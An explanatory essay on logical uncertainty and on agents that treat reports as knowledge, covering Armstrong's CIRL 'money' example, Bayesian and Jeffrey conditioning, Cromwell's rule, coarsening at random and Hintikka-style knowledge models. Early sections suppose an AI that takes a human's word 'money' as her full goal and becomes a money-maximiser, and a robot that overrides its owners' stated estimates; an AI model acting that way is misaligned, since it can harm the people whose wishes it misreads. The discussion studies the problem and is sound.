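# Treating uncertain facts as known: logical uncertainty and agents that reason about knowledge

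## The problem: taking a report for knowledge

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of rational belief, an agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program. People who model or build agents often assume, for convenience, that somebody already knows a certain fact. A robot's designers may assume that its user knows what she wants. A programmer may let a system rely on an earlier conclusion as though the reasoning behind it could not have gone wrong. Finding out the fact then only requires getting it from the source that is assumed to know it, but that source may be only probably right, or may never have worked out the answer. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts is called logical uncertainty, and it needs its own theory because standard probability theory does not allow for it.

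Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described one case of the problem in a post of 1 April 2019, *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed among new research posts on 10 May (MIRI, 2019). He was considering methods for teaching machines what people want, particularly cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. A reward function gives a number to each outcome. Armstrong writes the human's true reward function as R(θ), where the reward parameter θ specifies what she wants.

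He grants that the assumption is acceptable within the model and can lead to useful systems. But he objects that it is false, and compares two hypotheses to show why that matters. In the first, the human knows the true R(θ). In the second, she has a collection of partial models, which are mental pictures of bits of life, and clear preferences within each. She is a bounded agent, and the symbols she thinks with refer clearly to the world only in standard situations. Her stated preferences simplify whichever partial model she has in mind at the time. Under this hypothesis, R(θ) is not already in her head, so some process of synthesis has to construct it from the partial models.

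Now an AI asks her what she really wants, and she answers "Money." The AI asks whether she is sure. She says yes.

Armstrong thinks this ends in disaster under most versions of the hypothesis that she knows R(θ). She stated her preference and added nothing when she had the chance to clarify it, so the AI becomes a money-maximiser. Under the hypothesis of partial models, the AI keeps asking questions. It tries out cases in which she has money without the things that usually go with it, such as one where she is very rich but can buy nothing and is despised by everyone. Armstrong claims only that the AI will investigate further, not that the synthesis will succeed. He concludes that assuming the human knows R(θ) is harmless in many circumstances but disastrous in extreme ones.

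In ordinary life, money buys things and usually brings some standing, so a modest assistant that helps her earn more serves her quite well whichever hypothesis is true. A much more powerful system can create situations where she has the money but not the things or standing it usually brings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper by remarking that humans are prone to mis-stating their objectives, and they give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Yet in their formal game the human observes θ at the start, and so could misstate what they want but could not be ignorant of it. Hadfield-Menell has since acknowledged clear mismatches between the CIRL problem and reality, including an assumption about humans, according to the interview summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*.

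### What "yes" does to the AI's beliefs

Armstrong offers the conversation as an illustration and doesn't support it with a formal model or an experiment. Basic probability theory shows where the reasoning goes wrong.

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a statement. Someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Credences in a set of possibilities that exclude one another and leave nothing out should be non-negative and sum to 1. When evidence E comes in, the agent conditions on it: it replaces its credence in each hypothesis H by P(H | E), the credence in H given E, which sets E itself to probability 1. For two rival hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule takes its simplest form in odds, the ratio of one credence to the other:

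$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Suppose the AI is considering just two values of θ. Under Narrow, the human wants money whatever else happens. Under Broad, she wants what money ordinarily brings. The AI starts with odds of 1 to 9, a credence of 0.1 in Narrow. The evidence E is that she said "money" and then "yes". To use the rule, the AI also needs a speaker model, meaning an assumption about how likely she is to talk like this under each hypothesis. (The figures here are purely illustrative.)

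In the first case, the human knows θ and, as in CIRL, gains when the robot gets it right. If her wants were broad, she would surely have mentioned them when asked the second question. So the AI might put the probability of E at 0.99 under Narrow and 0.01 under Broad. The new odds are 1/9 × 99, or 11 to 1, and the AI's credence in Narrow rises from 0.1 to about 0.92. With Armstrong's bounded human, who uses "money" as a handy symbol for a bundle of things, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6. The new odds are then 1/9 × 1.5, or 1 to 6, so her two words raise the AI's credence from 0.1 to only about 0.14.

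Both times, the AI applied the rule correctly and conditioned on the true statement that she spoke those words. The results differed only because the speaker models did. In the limiting case, where the AI assumes that a human with broad wants could never have answered as she did, P(E | Broad) is 0 and its credence in Narrow becomes 1. Conditioning can never lower a credence of 1. The AI now treats Narrow as known, and it has no reason to ask about riches and contempt, since no answer could change its mind about θ. At odds of 11 to 1 it might still ask, if asking takes little effort and a mistake would be serious, which may be why Armstrong wrote "most versions" rather than "all".

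The bounded speaker can learn a lot from the question. Suppose she would recoil from being rich and despised with probability 0.05 under Narrow and 0.9 under Broad. If she does recoil, the odds on Narrow fall from 1:6 to 1:108.

But by Armstrong's own account, her symbols work well only in standard situations, and owning a fortune that buys nothing is not one. So her answers deserve the least trust on the questions that best separate the hypotheses, a problem he doesn't address in the post. For roughly this reason, the research agenda he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations. The AI's task is therefore harder than the money conversation suggests, because it has to ask about strange cases and then discount the answers.

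### X knows F, so X's report settles F

The faulty reasoning in the conversation has the general form "X knows F, so X's report settles F." X can be a user, a witness, the agent's earlier self or its chain of reasoning.

The pattern has respectable philosophical support. *Knowledge*, a chapter of a monograph from Open Book Publishers, defends the view that a person may properly take whatever she knows as given in every inquiry she is conducting or should be conducting. A companion chapter, *Inquiry*, considers the philosopher Jessica Brown's objection that in many cases a person intuitively counts as knowing something but should still check it. A nurse who knows her patient's blood group, for example, should still read the label on the bag. If Brown is right, "Are you sure?" can be a sensible question even to someone who knows. Usually, though, the pattern fails because X doesn't know F in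 the first place, which can happen in quite different ways.

X may be wrong, or be right only with some probability. People misremember and misspeak, and they also make factual mistakes about what would satisfy them. Someone may want to date a particular person because he believes it would make him happy and respected, when it would do neither. A listener can learn from a track record of such mistakes. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, a companion to the post on known information, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot crossing a grid of objects, some of which its owners would hate to see crushed. With hindsight, the owners value one object in three, but they first estimate one in twelve. They revise this to one in nine after some breakages, then stop at one in six after repeated reminders that they always guess too low. The robot can see that they are still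 guessing too low and goes straight to one in three.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked what happens if the humans leave out a doubt altogether. Suppose they specify that a certain kind of computation has value 0, with no uncertainty, and are badly wrong. The robot then holds the claim with probability 1, and it is hard to see how it could deduce the error. Armstrong conceded that the last part of his proposal was more aspirational than developed. Abram Demski replied with a post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it. Demski withdrew his earlier claim that proper Bayesian reasoning prevents at least the mildest form of this, in which picking the option with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. He said he did not fully understand Armstrong's position and was not answering it directly,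 so his post doesn't refute the grid example. It is still a reason to doubt that replacing false certainty with honest uncertainty solves every such problem.

### A covered coin and a digit of pi

X may also have every premise needed for a conclusion without having drawn it. A chess player knows all the rules, and the rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but even an honest and careful player can't report the answer.

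Someone has tossed a coin and covered it with her hand. A credence of 0.5 seems right for the claim that it landed heads, and also for the claim that the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Both answers are already fixed, so the 0.5 measures only ignorance. But the uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because it can be settled by looking at the coin and not by thought alone. The uncertainty about the digit is logical, because a finite computation would settle it without any observation.

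A deeper difference is that "heads" and "tails" are both consistent with everything the guesser accepts, while either "odd" or "even" contradicts the definition of pi, though she can't say which. Standard probability theory divides credence only among coherent possibilities, so under it she must give the true answer about pi credence 1 and the false one credence 0. The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

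An agent that ignores this and reasons in the ordinary way from a credence of 0.5 can reach absurd conclusions. The agent gives the false claim about the digit's parity a credence of 0.5. That claim is a logical falsehood, so it implies anything, including that the agent will win a billion dollars by betting on the digit. The agent concludes that the bet has an expected value of at least 500 million dollars and that it should pay that much to take it. Theories of logical uncertainty try to explain how a credence of 0.5 can be reasonable here without allowing such arguments.

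Bayes' rule makes the same assumption. It requires P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and an agent has to know what the hypothesis implies to know that number. The AI in the money conversation already had the figures 0.9 and 0.6. A real system would have to derive such figures from a theory of how people with broad wants talk, and it might not have finished the derivation.

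Armstrong's description of the human as a bounded agent connects his post to logical uncertainty and reflective consistency, though the post names neither. If her partial models and a fixed recipe for synthesis together determine R(θ), then she is in roughly the same position with R(θ) as the person guessing the digit of pi, because she has the premises but nobody has run the calculation. Asking her whether she is sure gives her no time to run it. A bounded agent that reflects on this also has to decide how far to trust its earlier conclusions and whether to keep the rules it used to reach them. Those decisions raise the question of reflective consistency, the property of an agent that would not, by its own standards, choose to replace its way of reasoning or deciding.

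### When there is nothing settled to report

The comparison with pi holds only if the method of synthesis is fixed. Armstrong's research agenda leaves many choices open about how to combine a person's preferences, and he hopes they won't matter much. If they do matter, there may be no fact about R(θ) until somebody makes them.

Philosophers who study vagueness know this situation. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field gives the ordinary example of "rich", which neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to certain moderately rich people. He also asks whether "heavier than", as people used it before Newton, stood for having greater mass or having greater weight. Those people had never needed to separate the two, so questioning them further about what they meant would not have helped. Stuart Armstrong came to a similar problem from machine learning.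 AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is about extending concepts sensibly to situations unlike those in which an AI acquired them. One of its examples is how to extend "mass" after learning that the world obeys special relativity. The bounded human's "money" may be a word of this kind.

When Wei Dai questioned him under the companion post, Armstrong said he did not assume that humans know their utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes, much like R(θ)), or that watching them for longer would converge on a single one. He called this "fuzziness" rather than "uncertainty", because it would remain even if we knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. Wei Dai objected that a fuzzy goal could be enormously wasteful, since the AI would use resources on values that people might have but don't. Armstrong accepted that known loss to avoid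 the likely failure of maximising the wrong thing.

It is disputed whether credences are useful here. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* lists, among the things Bayesians take for granted, that propositions are either true or false, and "she wants money for its own sake" may be neither. A Bayesian can answer by adding a hidden variable for what the sentence means and remaining somewhat uncertain about it even after conditioning on the entire physical state of the world. The mathematics allows this, but no observation will ever reveal the variable's value, and it is not obvious what a credence of 0.7 in one of those values would be about.

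*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that representing people's values with a utility function neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks one against the other. If someone's career and friendships are incommensurable, she has no rate of exchange between them to report, though she may name one if an AI presses her. Armstrong warns in his agenda that asking can create a preference where none existed. An AI that treated her answer as a report of a preference she already had would not notice that its own question had produced that preference.

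## Updating on a fact that is only probably true

Even when there is a settled fact and the source is usually right, taking a report for knowledge can be expensive. The simplest case is a single report with a known error rate. (The figures in the electrician's story below are made up.)

An electrician needs to know whether a circuit is dead. Let F be the statement that it is, and suppose her credence in F is 0.5. A colleague who is right 95% of the time, for both dead and live circuits, tells her it is dead. This multiplies her odds on F by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so her credence should now be 0.95. Instead she writes "circuit dead" in the job log, leaves out the 95%, and treats F as known from then on.

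Starting work without further precautions amounts to a bet. She gains 1 if the circuit is dead and loses 30 if it is live. With F at probability 1, she expects to gain 1. With F at 0.95, her expectation is

$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times(-30)=-0.55$$

so she accepts a bet that she ought to turn down. The gap between the two expectations is 1.55, which is the 0.05 she left out of the log multiplied by the 31 points between the two outcomes. If the possible loss had been 10, the bet would have been worth taking at either credence, and the missing 5% would have done no harm. At a credence of 0.95 the bet only turns bad once the loss exceeds 19.

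Like the AI in the money conversation, she has also lost any reason to check. Suppose someone offers her a perfect test of whether the job is safe. At a credence of 0.95, she would refuse the job without the test. With it, she could do the job whenever it was safe, for an average gain of 0.95, so the test would be worth 0.95 to her. At a credence of 1, the test is worth nothing to her.

Now a test lamp lights when she happens to touch it to the wire. The lamp would light with probability 0.01 if the circuit were dead and 0.9 if it were live. If her credence in F was 0.95, her odds go from 19:1 to 19:90 and her credence falls to about 0.17. If she holds F at 1, her credence stays there, because odds of 1:0 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 1:0, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains. She has to dismiss the light as a one-in-a-hundred fluke,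 and testing with more lamps won't change her credence. Before asking her colleague, she could have worked out that her logging habit loses on average, which would have been a reason to change it, but once she holds F at 1, her calculations no longer show the loss.

### Twenty entries in the log

Suppose the log contains twenty entries like this one, about twenty circuits, and the errors are independent. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. With only fourteen entries, the probability that all are true is already below one half. Someone who treats each entry as known also treats it as known that all twenty are true, and so is willing to plan a job that is safe only if every circuit is dead.

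Without independence, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the errors always occur together, for example because the colleague either read the floor plan correctly or held it upside down. It is 0 if exactly one entry is always wrong. This second case has the same structure as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing. Anyone who treats every claim with a probability of at least 0.95 as known must accept that each ticket will lose, while also knowing that one will win. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises in a lottery with a thousand tickets.

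The preface paradox is less artificial. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, yet she writes in the preface that some mistakes surely remain. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but if the preface is right, at least one of the claims is false.

Credences work in both cases. Someone can consistently have a credence of 0.95 in each statement and 0.36, or even 0, in all of them together. A contradiction appears only if she rounds each 0.95 up to 1. But she can no longer accept "A and B" just because she accepts A and accepts B. She also has to know how the errors in the two statements are related.

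### Cromwell's rule

The obvious remedy is never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to a contingent statement, meaning one that logic alone doesn't make true or false. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed adding a requirement of this kind to the usual rules of probability, that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should get probability zero. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's best-known illustration. He recommends leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts bringing back samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

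A modeler can assign probability zero to a hypothesis without realizing it. Lindley imagines a scientist who models a string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one, because the model gives probability zero to a biased coin. A model with an unknown bias fixes this, but after a strictly alternating string such as 010101, it still predicts a one with probability of about one half. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can learn alternation but not repeated triplets. Each model implicitly gives probability zero to the pattern that the next model can learn. Lindley advises working with a simplified model but being ready to abandon it when the data look wrong.

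He exempts logic from the rule. A long and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of pi, and he sees nothing wrong with assigning probability 1 to the result. However, a bounded agent may not be certain that its calculation was accurate.

Conditioning on F gives the negation of F probability 0, even if the electrician gave it a positive probability beforehand. If she is to follow Cromwell's rule after her colleague has spoken as well as before, she can't condition on F. She can either use a different update or condition on something other than F, and the rule doesn't determine which.

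### Changing the update: Jeffrey conditioning

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way to update on experiences that make a statement more probable without making it certain. Suppose the electrician had no colleague to ask, and only glimpsed a pilot light in a dark basement. It seemed to be out. She can't put into words exactly what she saw, so she has no statement to condition on, but the glimpse has raised her credence in F to 0.95.

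Let the possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another and leave nothing out. Experience fixes new credences P*(Eᵢ) in them. In the form given by Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey's rule then sets the new credence in any other statement A to

$$P^*(A)=\sum_i P(A\mid E_i)\,P^*(E_i)$$

Ordinary conditioning is the special case where one of the new credences is 1. Suppose a freezer on the circuit would be thawing with probability 0.9 if the circuit were dead and 0.02 if it were live. After the glimpse, her credence that it is thawing should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.856. Treating F as known would give 0.9. Her credence in F stays at 0.95, so the test lamp can still lower it to 0.17.

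However, *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) repeats the well-known result that the order in which Jeffrey's rule is applied to two pieces of uncertain evidence can change the answer. If one glimpse sets her credence in F to 0.95 and the next sets it to 0.6, she finishes at 0.6. In the reverse order she finishes at 0.95, because each new credence replaces the last.

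Whether this is a defect depends on what the 0.6 means. If it is her credence given everything she has seen so far, it should replace the 0.95. But if it is only what the other glimpse would have justified on its own, replacing the 0.95 discards the evidence behind it. She can avoid that by recording how much each glimpse multiplies her odds. Starting from even odds, a move to 0.95 multiplies them by 19 and a move to 0.6 by 1.5. Together they give odds of 28.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.97, in either order. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* suggests instead updating jointly on a mixture of the two pieces of evidence, but leaves the problem for future work.

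The choice of partition causes a more serious problem. Jeffrey's rule is appropriate only if the experience leaves the relative credences within each cell of the partition unchanged, so that P*(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ). *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) states a theorem that this condition, called rigidity, is equivalent to Jeffrey's formula.

Rigidity can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the electrician learns, after the glimpse, that the pilot light's bulb has blown, so the light would have been dark anyway. Her credence in F ought to go back to 0.5, but if she used the two-cell partition of F and not-F, it stays at 0.95. Before the glimpse, the bulb's state was independent of the circuit's, and she preserved that independence by keeping the old proportions within each cell. Jonathan Weisberg argued from such cases that both strict and Jeffrey conditioning rule out later revision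 when something undermines the original reasons. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that Weisberg had used a partition for which rigidity clearly fails.

Wagner's remedy works for the bulb. Using four cells, she might respond to the glimpse by assigning 0.90 to a dead circuit and a good bulb, 0.05 to a dead circuit and a blown bulb, just under 0.05 to a live circuit and a blown bulb, and the tiny remainder to a live circuit and a good bulb. Her probability for F is still 0.95, and it returns to about one half when she learns that the bulb is blown. But she had to include the bulb's condition in her partition before she learned anything about it, and no finite list covers everything that might be wrong with a glimpse.

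The formula also does not choose the partition for her. According to *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, if there are countably many possible states and all of them start with positive probability, any change of credences counts as Jeffrey conditioning on the partition that puts each state in its own cell. The formula therefore restricts her new credences only if she judges that the experience had no bearing on some of the differences between states. Diaconis and Zabell give an example with three trials, each resulting in a 0 or a 1, where the new information has no bearing on the order of the results. She can then group the eight possible sequences into four cells by their number of ones, and she needs new credences only for those four cells.

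### Conditioning on having been told

When there was a colleague, the electrician could also have used ordinary conditioning on "he told me that F" instead of on F. This is the calculation that gave 0.95. It still gives probability 1 to a contingent statement, and she may have misheard him, but she is far better placed to know what he said than to know the state of the wire.

Hild defended an update of this kind in *Auto-Epistemology and Updating* (1998), and Schoenfield gave an accuracy-based argument for it in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017). A scoring rule measures how close a person's credences come to the truth. It is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects their own credences to score better than any others. One such rule gives a credence of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false. With a 0.95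 chance that F is true, the expected penalty is 0.0475 for a credence of 0.95 and 0.05 for a credence of 1. Rounding up adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, although it led the electrician into a bet with an expected loss of 0.55. An accuracy argument can therefore establish which credence is best without showing how much an error matters.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued that the plan of conditioning on whatever one learns has the highest expected accuracy. Schoenfield shows that their result assumes the agent is certain that anything she learns will be true, and that the things she might learn form a partition. Together, these assumptions amount to the agent being certain that, for each thing P she might learn, she will learn P if and only if P is true. In Schoenfield's counterexample, someone is about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. She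 can reasonably think it may be raining there even if she doesn't learn that it is, because she might hear only static.

The general proof starts from the fact that exactly one statement will be the strongest thing the agent learns, counting "nothing new" as a possibility. So the statements of the form "the strongest thing I learned is P" always form a partition, even when the Ps themselves don't. Greaves and Wallace's theorem then applies to those statements, and the most accurate plan on learning P is to condition on having learned P. Because the electrician's evidence might include a falsehood, this plan leaves her credence in F at 0.95, whereas conditioning on F itself would raise it to 1.

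Conditioning on having learned P makes the agent certain that she learned it, so a rational agent could never be in doubt about what her evidence was. Not everyone will accept this. Aaron Bronfman had objected to a similar rule on the grounds that an agent should be held only to procedures it can competently carry out, and someone may learn P without realising it. Schoenfield answers that Greaves and Wallace were studying ideal information processing, and that going from P to "I learned P" is one more operation on P. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does little to help a bounded agent. For agents that misjudge what they have learned, *Updating for Externalists* proposes an update that agrees with Hild's and Schoenfield's in the cases Hild and Schoenfield had in mind.

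### How the report was selected

Conditioning on having been told F requires a speaker model, and the Monty Hall puzzle shows how much the answer can depend on that model. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is and opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Should you switch to door 2?

If you condition on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 come out equally likely and there is no reason to switch. But what you observed was Monty opening door 3. He had to open it if the car was behind door 2. If the car was behind door 1 he had a choice, and he took door 3 with some probability q. So

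$$P(\text{car behind 1}\mid\text{Monty opens 3})=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

If he chooses evenly, q is 1/2 and your door has the car with probability 1/3, so you should switch. The answer of 1/2 is right only if q is 1, meaning he always opens door 3 when he can. In that case, if he had opened door 2, you would have known the car was behind door 3, and conditioning on "not behind door 2" would have missed that.

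Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the mistake as conditioning in the wrong space. The naive space contains only the possible states of the world, here the three positions of the car. The sophisticated space pairs each state with what the agent might observe in it. Conditioning always works in the sophisticated space. It works in the naive space exactly when a condition called coarsening at random (CAR) holds. For a report that the true state w lies in some set U, the condition is

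$$P(\text{report }U\mid w)=P(\text{report }U\mid w')\quad\text{for all }w,w'\text{ in }U$$

where w and w′ are any states with positive probability. In words, once it is settled that U is true, the choice to report U must not depend on which state in U is the real one. Monty breaks the condition unless q is 1, because he is more likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that CAR is guaranteed to hold only when the possible reports never overlap. When there are just two possible reports, both with some chance of being made, CAR can't hold for both unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. Suppose someone rolls a die in secret and tells you either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, tossing a coin to decide when both are true. You hear "between 1 and 4". Naive conditioning gives a probability of 1/2 to the result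 being 3 or 4, but the right answer is 1/3, because half the time that a 3 or 4 came up you would have heard the other report. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), which uses this example, points out that no way of choosing between the two reports would satisfy CAR. It proposes update rules for people who don't know how the report was selected and so can't condition in the larger space.

Researchers may never be able to tell from the data alone that coarsening at random (CAR) fails. They often assume that a drug affected the patients who dropped out of a trial as it did everyone else, which is a form of CAR. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern in the reports is compatible with CAR when there are finitely many possible reports. Researchers therefore need outside knowledge of why patients leave. In one study, the physicians judged that the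 drug had affected the dropouts very differently.

Jeffrey conditioning has the same problem. Grünwald and Halpern show that it gives the right answer in the naive space only if, within each cell of the partition, every state was equally likely to produce that set of new credences. They consider this condition even stricter than ordinary CAR.

The same objection applies to the electrician's 95%. Suppose a foreman asks four colleagues, each independently right 95% of the time, and tells her "dead" if any of them says it. She will almost always hear this if the circuit is dead, but she will also hear it with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19, if the circuit is live. The odds on F therefore rise only to about 5.4 to 1, a credence of 0.84. She hears the same word about the same circuit, originally from someone with the same track record. If she doesn't know about the foreman, she will still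 be overconfident after conditioning on "I was told F" with the old figures.

### When treating something as known is reasonable

Nobody can model every foreman, and Grünwald and Halpern themselves give a reason for staying in a small space. A computer tracking which of 100 people have a disease has 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds to consider, far too many to list. It could instead store what people have told it, but checking a possible world against a long list of statements may be hard, and the list may outgrow its memory. Even the twenty circuits have over a million combinations of dead and live, and if the errors can depend on one another in any way, the electrician needs a credence for each combination.

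Lindley offers some reassurance about simplifying. Let M be a statement with probability 1 − ε. For any other statement X,

$$|P(X)-P(X\mid M)|=\varepsilon\,|P(X\mid\text{not }M)-P(X\mid M)|\le\varepsilon$$

(He gives the looser bound of 2ε.) So reasoning as if M were true shifts no probability by more than the chance that M is false. With F at 0.95, none of the electrician's probabilities can be off by more than 0.05. That error is small, but with 31 points at stake it led to an error of 1.55 in her bet. The bound also stays small only while ε does, and after the test lamp lights up, her ε for F should be about 0.83. To notice that she can no longer safely treat F as true, she needs to have kept some record that F was uncertain.

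Some philosophers base their accounts of belief on the same need to simplify. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder hold that to believe something is to be disposed, by default, to reason as if it were true, though they allow exceptions when a mistake would be serious. Brian Weatherson, whose chapter *Knowledge* lets people take what they know as given, holds that believing something also involves taking it as given. He explains this by comparing conditional and unconditional questions. For the electrician, these are "Should I start work if the circuit is dead?" and "Should I start work?" If she could lose 10, she should answer yes to both, so treating F as known saves effort without changing her answer. If she could lose 30, the answers differ, and she can no longer take F as given. By the same comparison, she can't conclude from the log that all twenty circuits are dead, because she should be certain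 of this conditional on every entry being true, but give it a probability of only 0.36 without that condition.

Making the comparison properly would take the calculation she hoped to avoid, so in practice she has to rely on rough signs, such as a large possible loss or a surprising observation. But these signs come up in particular decisions, and the log entry remains for later ones. She may have written "circuit dead" when deciding whether to order a new fuse, for which a probability of 0.95 was plenty. Someone who reads the entry next week before touching the wire needs to know that it came from a colleague who is wrong one time in twenty.

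## Agents that are wrong about what they know

Suppose the electrician's firm requires anyone who finds a dead circuit to log it at once, and everyone obeys. The log has no entry for the circuit in front of her, so if she remembers the rule, she can conclude that nobody has found this circuit dead. If she only reads the entries, she misses this because she hasn't treated her own lack of information as evidence. She would be making this mistake even if every entry were certain to be true.

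Philosophers and economists study agents' mistakes about what they know using a model in which knowing something means having ruled out every possibility where it is false.

### Knowledge as ruling things out

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced the model in 1962. It starts with a set of possible worlds, each of which settles all the relevant facts. For each world w, R(w) is the set of worlds that the agent can't rule out when w is the actual one. The agent knows p in w if p is true in every world in R(w). If p stands for the set of worlds where it is true, and Kp for "the agent knows p", then

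$$Kp=\{w : R(w)\subseteq p\}$$

An agent that fits this definition is logically omniscient, because anything that follows from p is true wherever p is true. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, remarks that such an agent knows Fermat's Last Theorem by knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. He accepts the idealisation for his argument because if a perfect logician can be badly misled about what she knows, ordinary people can be too.

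Three principles about knowledge correspond to conditions on R. Under the truth principle, the agent knows only what is true, which requires w always to belong to R(w). Under positive introspection, also called the KK principle, an agent that knows p knows that it knows p. This holds if R(v) lies inside R(w) whenever the agent in w can't rule out v, so that in v it would have ruled out at least as much. Under negative introspection, an agent that doesn't know p knows that it doesn't. This requires R(w) to lie inside R(v) for every v that the agent in w can't rule out.

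When all three hold, R(v) and R(w) are the same set whenever v is in R(w), so the sets divide the worlds into cells that never overlap. This is the partition model of information, which Robert Aumann made standard in economics. For example, if a thermometer shows whole degrees, all the temperatures that round to 20 form one cell. At any of them, you would see "20" and rule out every temperature outside the cell.

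### When free information does harm

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. If looking costs nothing, then by your present lights, looking first and choosing afterwards is at least as good as choosing now. Let g be the best choice without looking, and let the cells C form the partition that looking would give you. Then

$$\sum_C P(C)\,E[u(g)\mid C]\;\le\;\sum_C P(C)\,\max_x E[u(x)\mid C]$$

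The left side is the expected utility of choosing g now, split up by cell. The right side is the expected utility of first finding out which cell you are in and then taking the best option x there. Since g is still available in every cell, the best option is at least as good as g, so the right side is at least as large as the left.

The proof needs a partition for one step, which equates the average an agent maximises with the average it gets. An agent that sees C picks whatever is best on average over the worlds in C, and it makes that choice in exactly those worlds. If the sets R(w) overlap, the agent in w still maximises over R(w), but in some of those worlds it would have had different information, so the average it maximises may have little to do with how well it does.

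Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper that had circulated since 1989, gives an example of the harm this can do. Here is a version with simpler numbers. The states a, b and c are equally likely. In a the agent can't rule out a or b, in b it knows the state is b, and in c it can't rule out b or c. A bet pays 1.5 in b and loses 1 in the other two states. Without any information, the agent would expect (1.5 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.17, so it would decline and get 0. With its information, it does this:

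| Actual state | States it can't rule out | What it expects from the bet | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | 0.25 | −1 |
| b | b | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | b, c | 0.25 | −1 |

The agent accepts the bet every time and loses 0.17 on average. State b comes up only a third of the time, but the agent counts it as a reason to bet in all three states.

The truth principle holds here, because the agent never rules out the actual state. Positive introspection also holds, but negative introspection fails. In a, the agent doesn't know that the state is b. It also doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge, because it can't rule out b, and in b it would know. An agent with negative introspection would reason that it would have noticed if the state were b, so it would decline the bet in a and c and average 0.5. Geanakoplos opens his paper with the exchange in which Sherlock Holmes draws a conclusion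 from a dog that did nothing in the night, and suspects that most economic actors are more like Dr Watson.

One of his own cases shows how someone could end up with information like this. An agent hears two reports, remembers the good news and disregards the bad. Let b be the state where both reports were good, and let a and c be the states where only the first or only the second was good. We leave out the state where both were bad. In a, the agent correctly remembers that the first report was good, but thinks the second may have been good too.

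An agent can lack negative introspection without being harmed by it. For example, an agent might always find a proof of a certain statement if the statement is true, but stay in doubt when it finds none, even though it could then conclude that the statement is false. If the statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the agent is offered a bet that gains 1 if it is true and loses 2 if it is false, the agent accepts only when it has a proof and averages 0.5. Without the search, it would do best to decline the bet and get 0. Geanakoplos counts knowledge from proofs among the kinds that don't fit the partition model. He also reports Shin's suggestion that only truth and positive introspection need hold for an agent that deduces what it knows from axioms.

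He proves that an agent does at least as well with its information as with any coarser partition, including no information at all, if the information satisfies truth, positive introspection, and a condition he calls nestedness. Nestedness means that any two of the sets R(w) are either disjoint or one contains the other. The three-state example violates it because {a, b} and {b, c} share b but neither contains the other. For memory, nestedness means that an agent that remembers one report also remembers every earlier report on a fixed list. This kind of loss can therefore affect someone who forgets the bad reports, but not someone who forgets the later ones.

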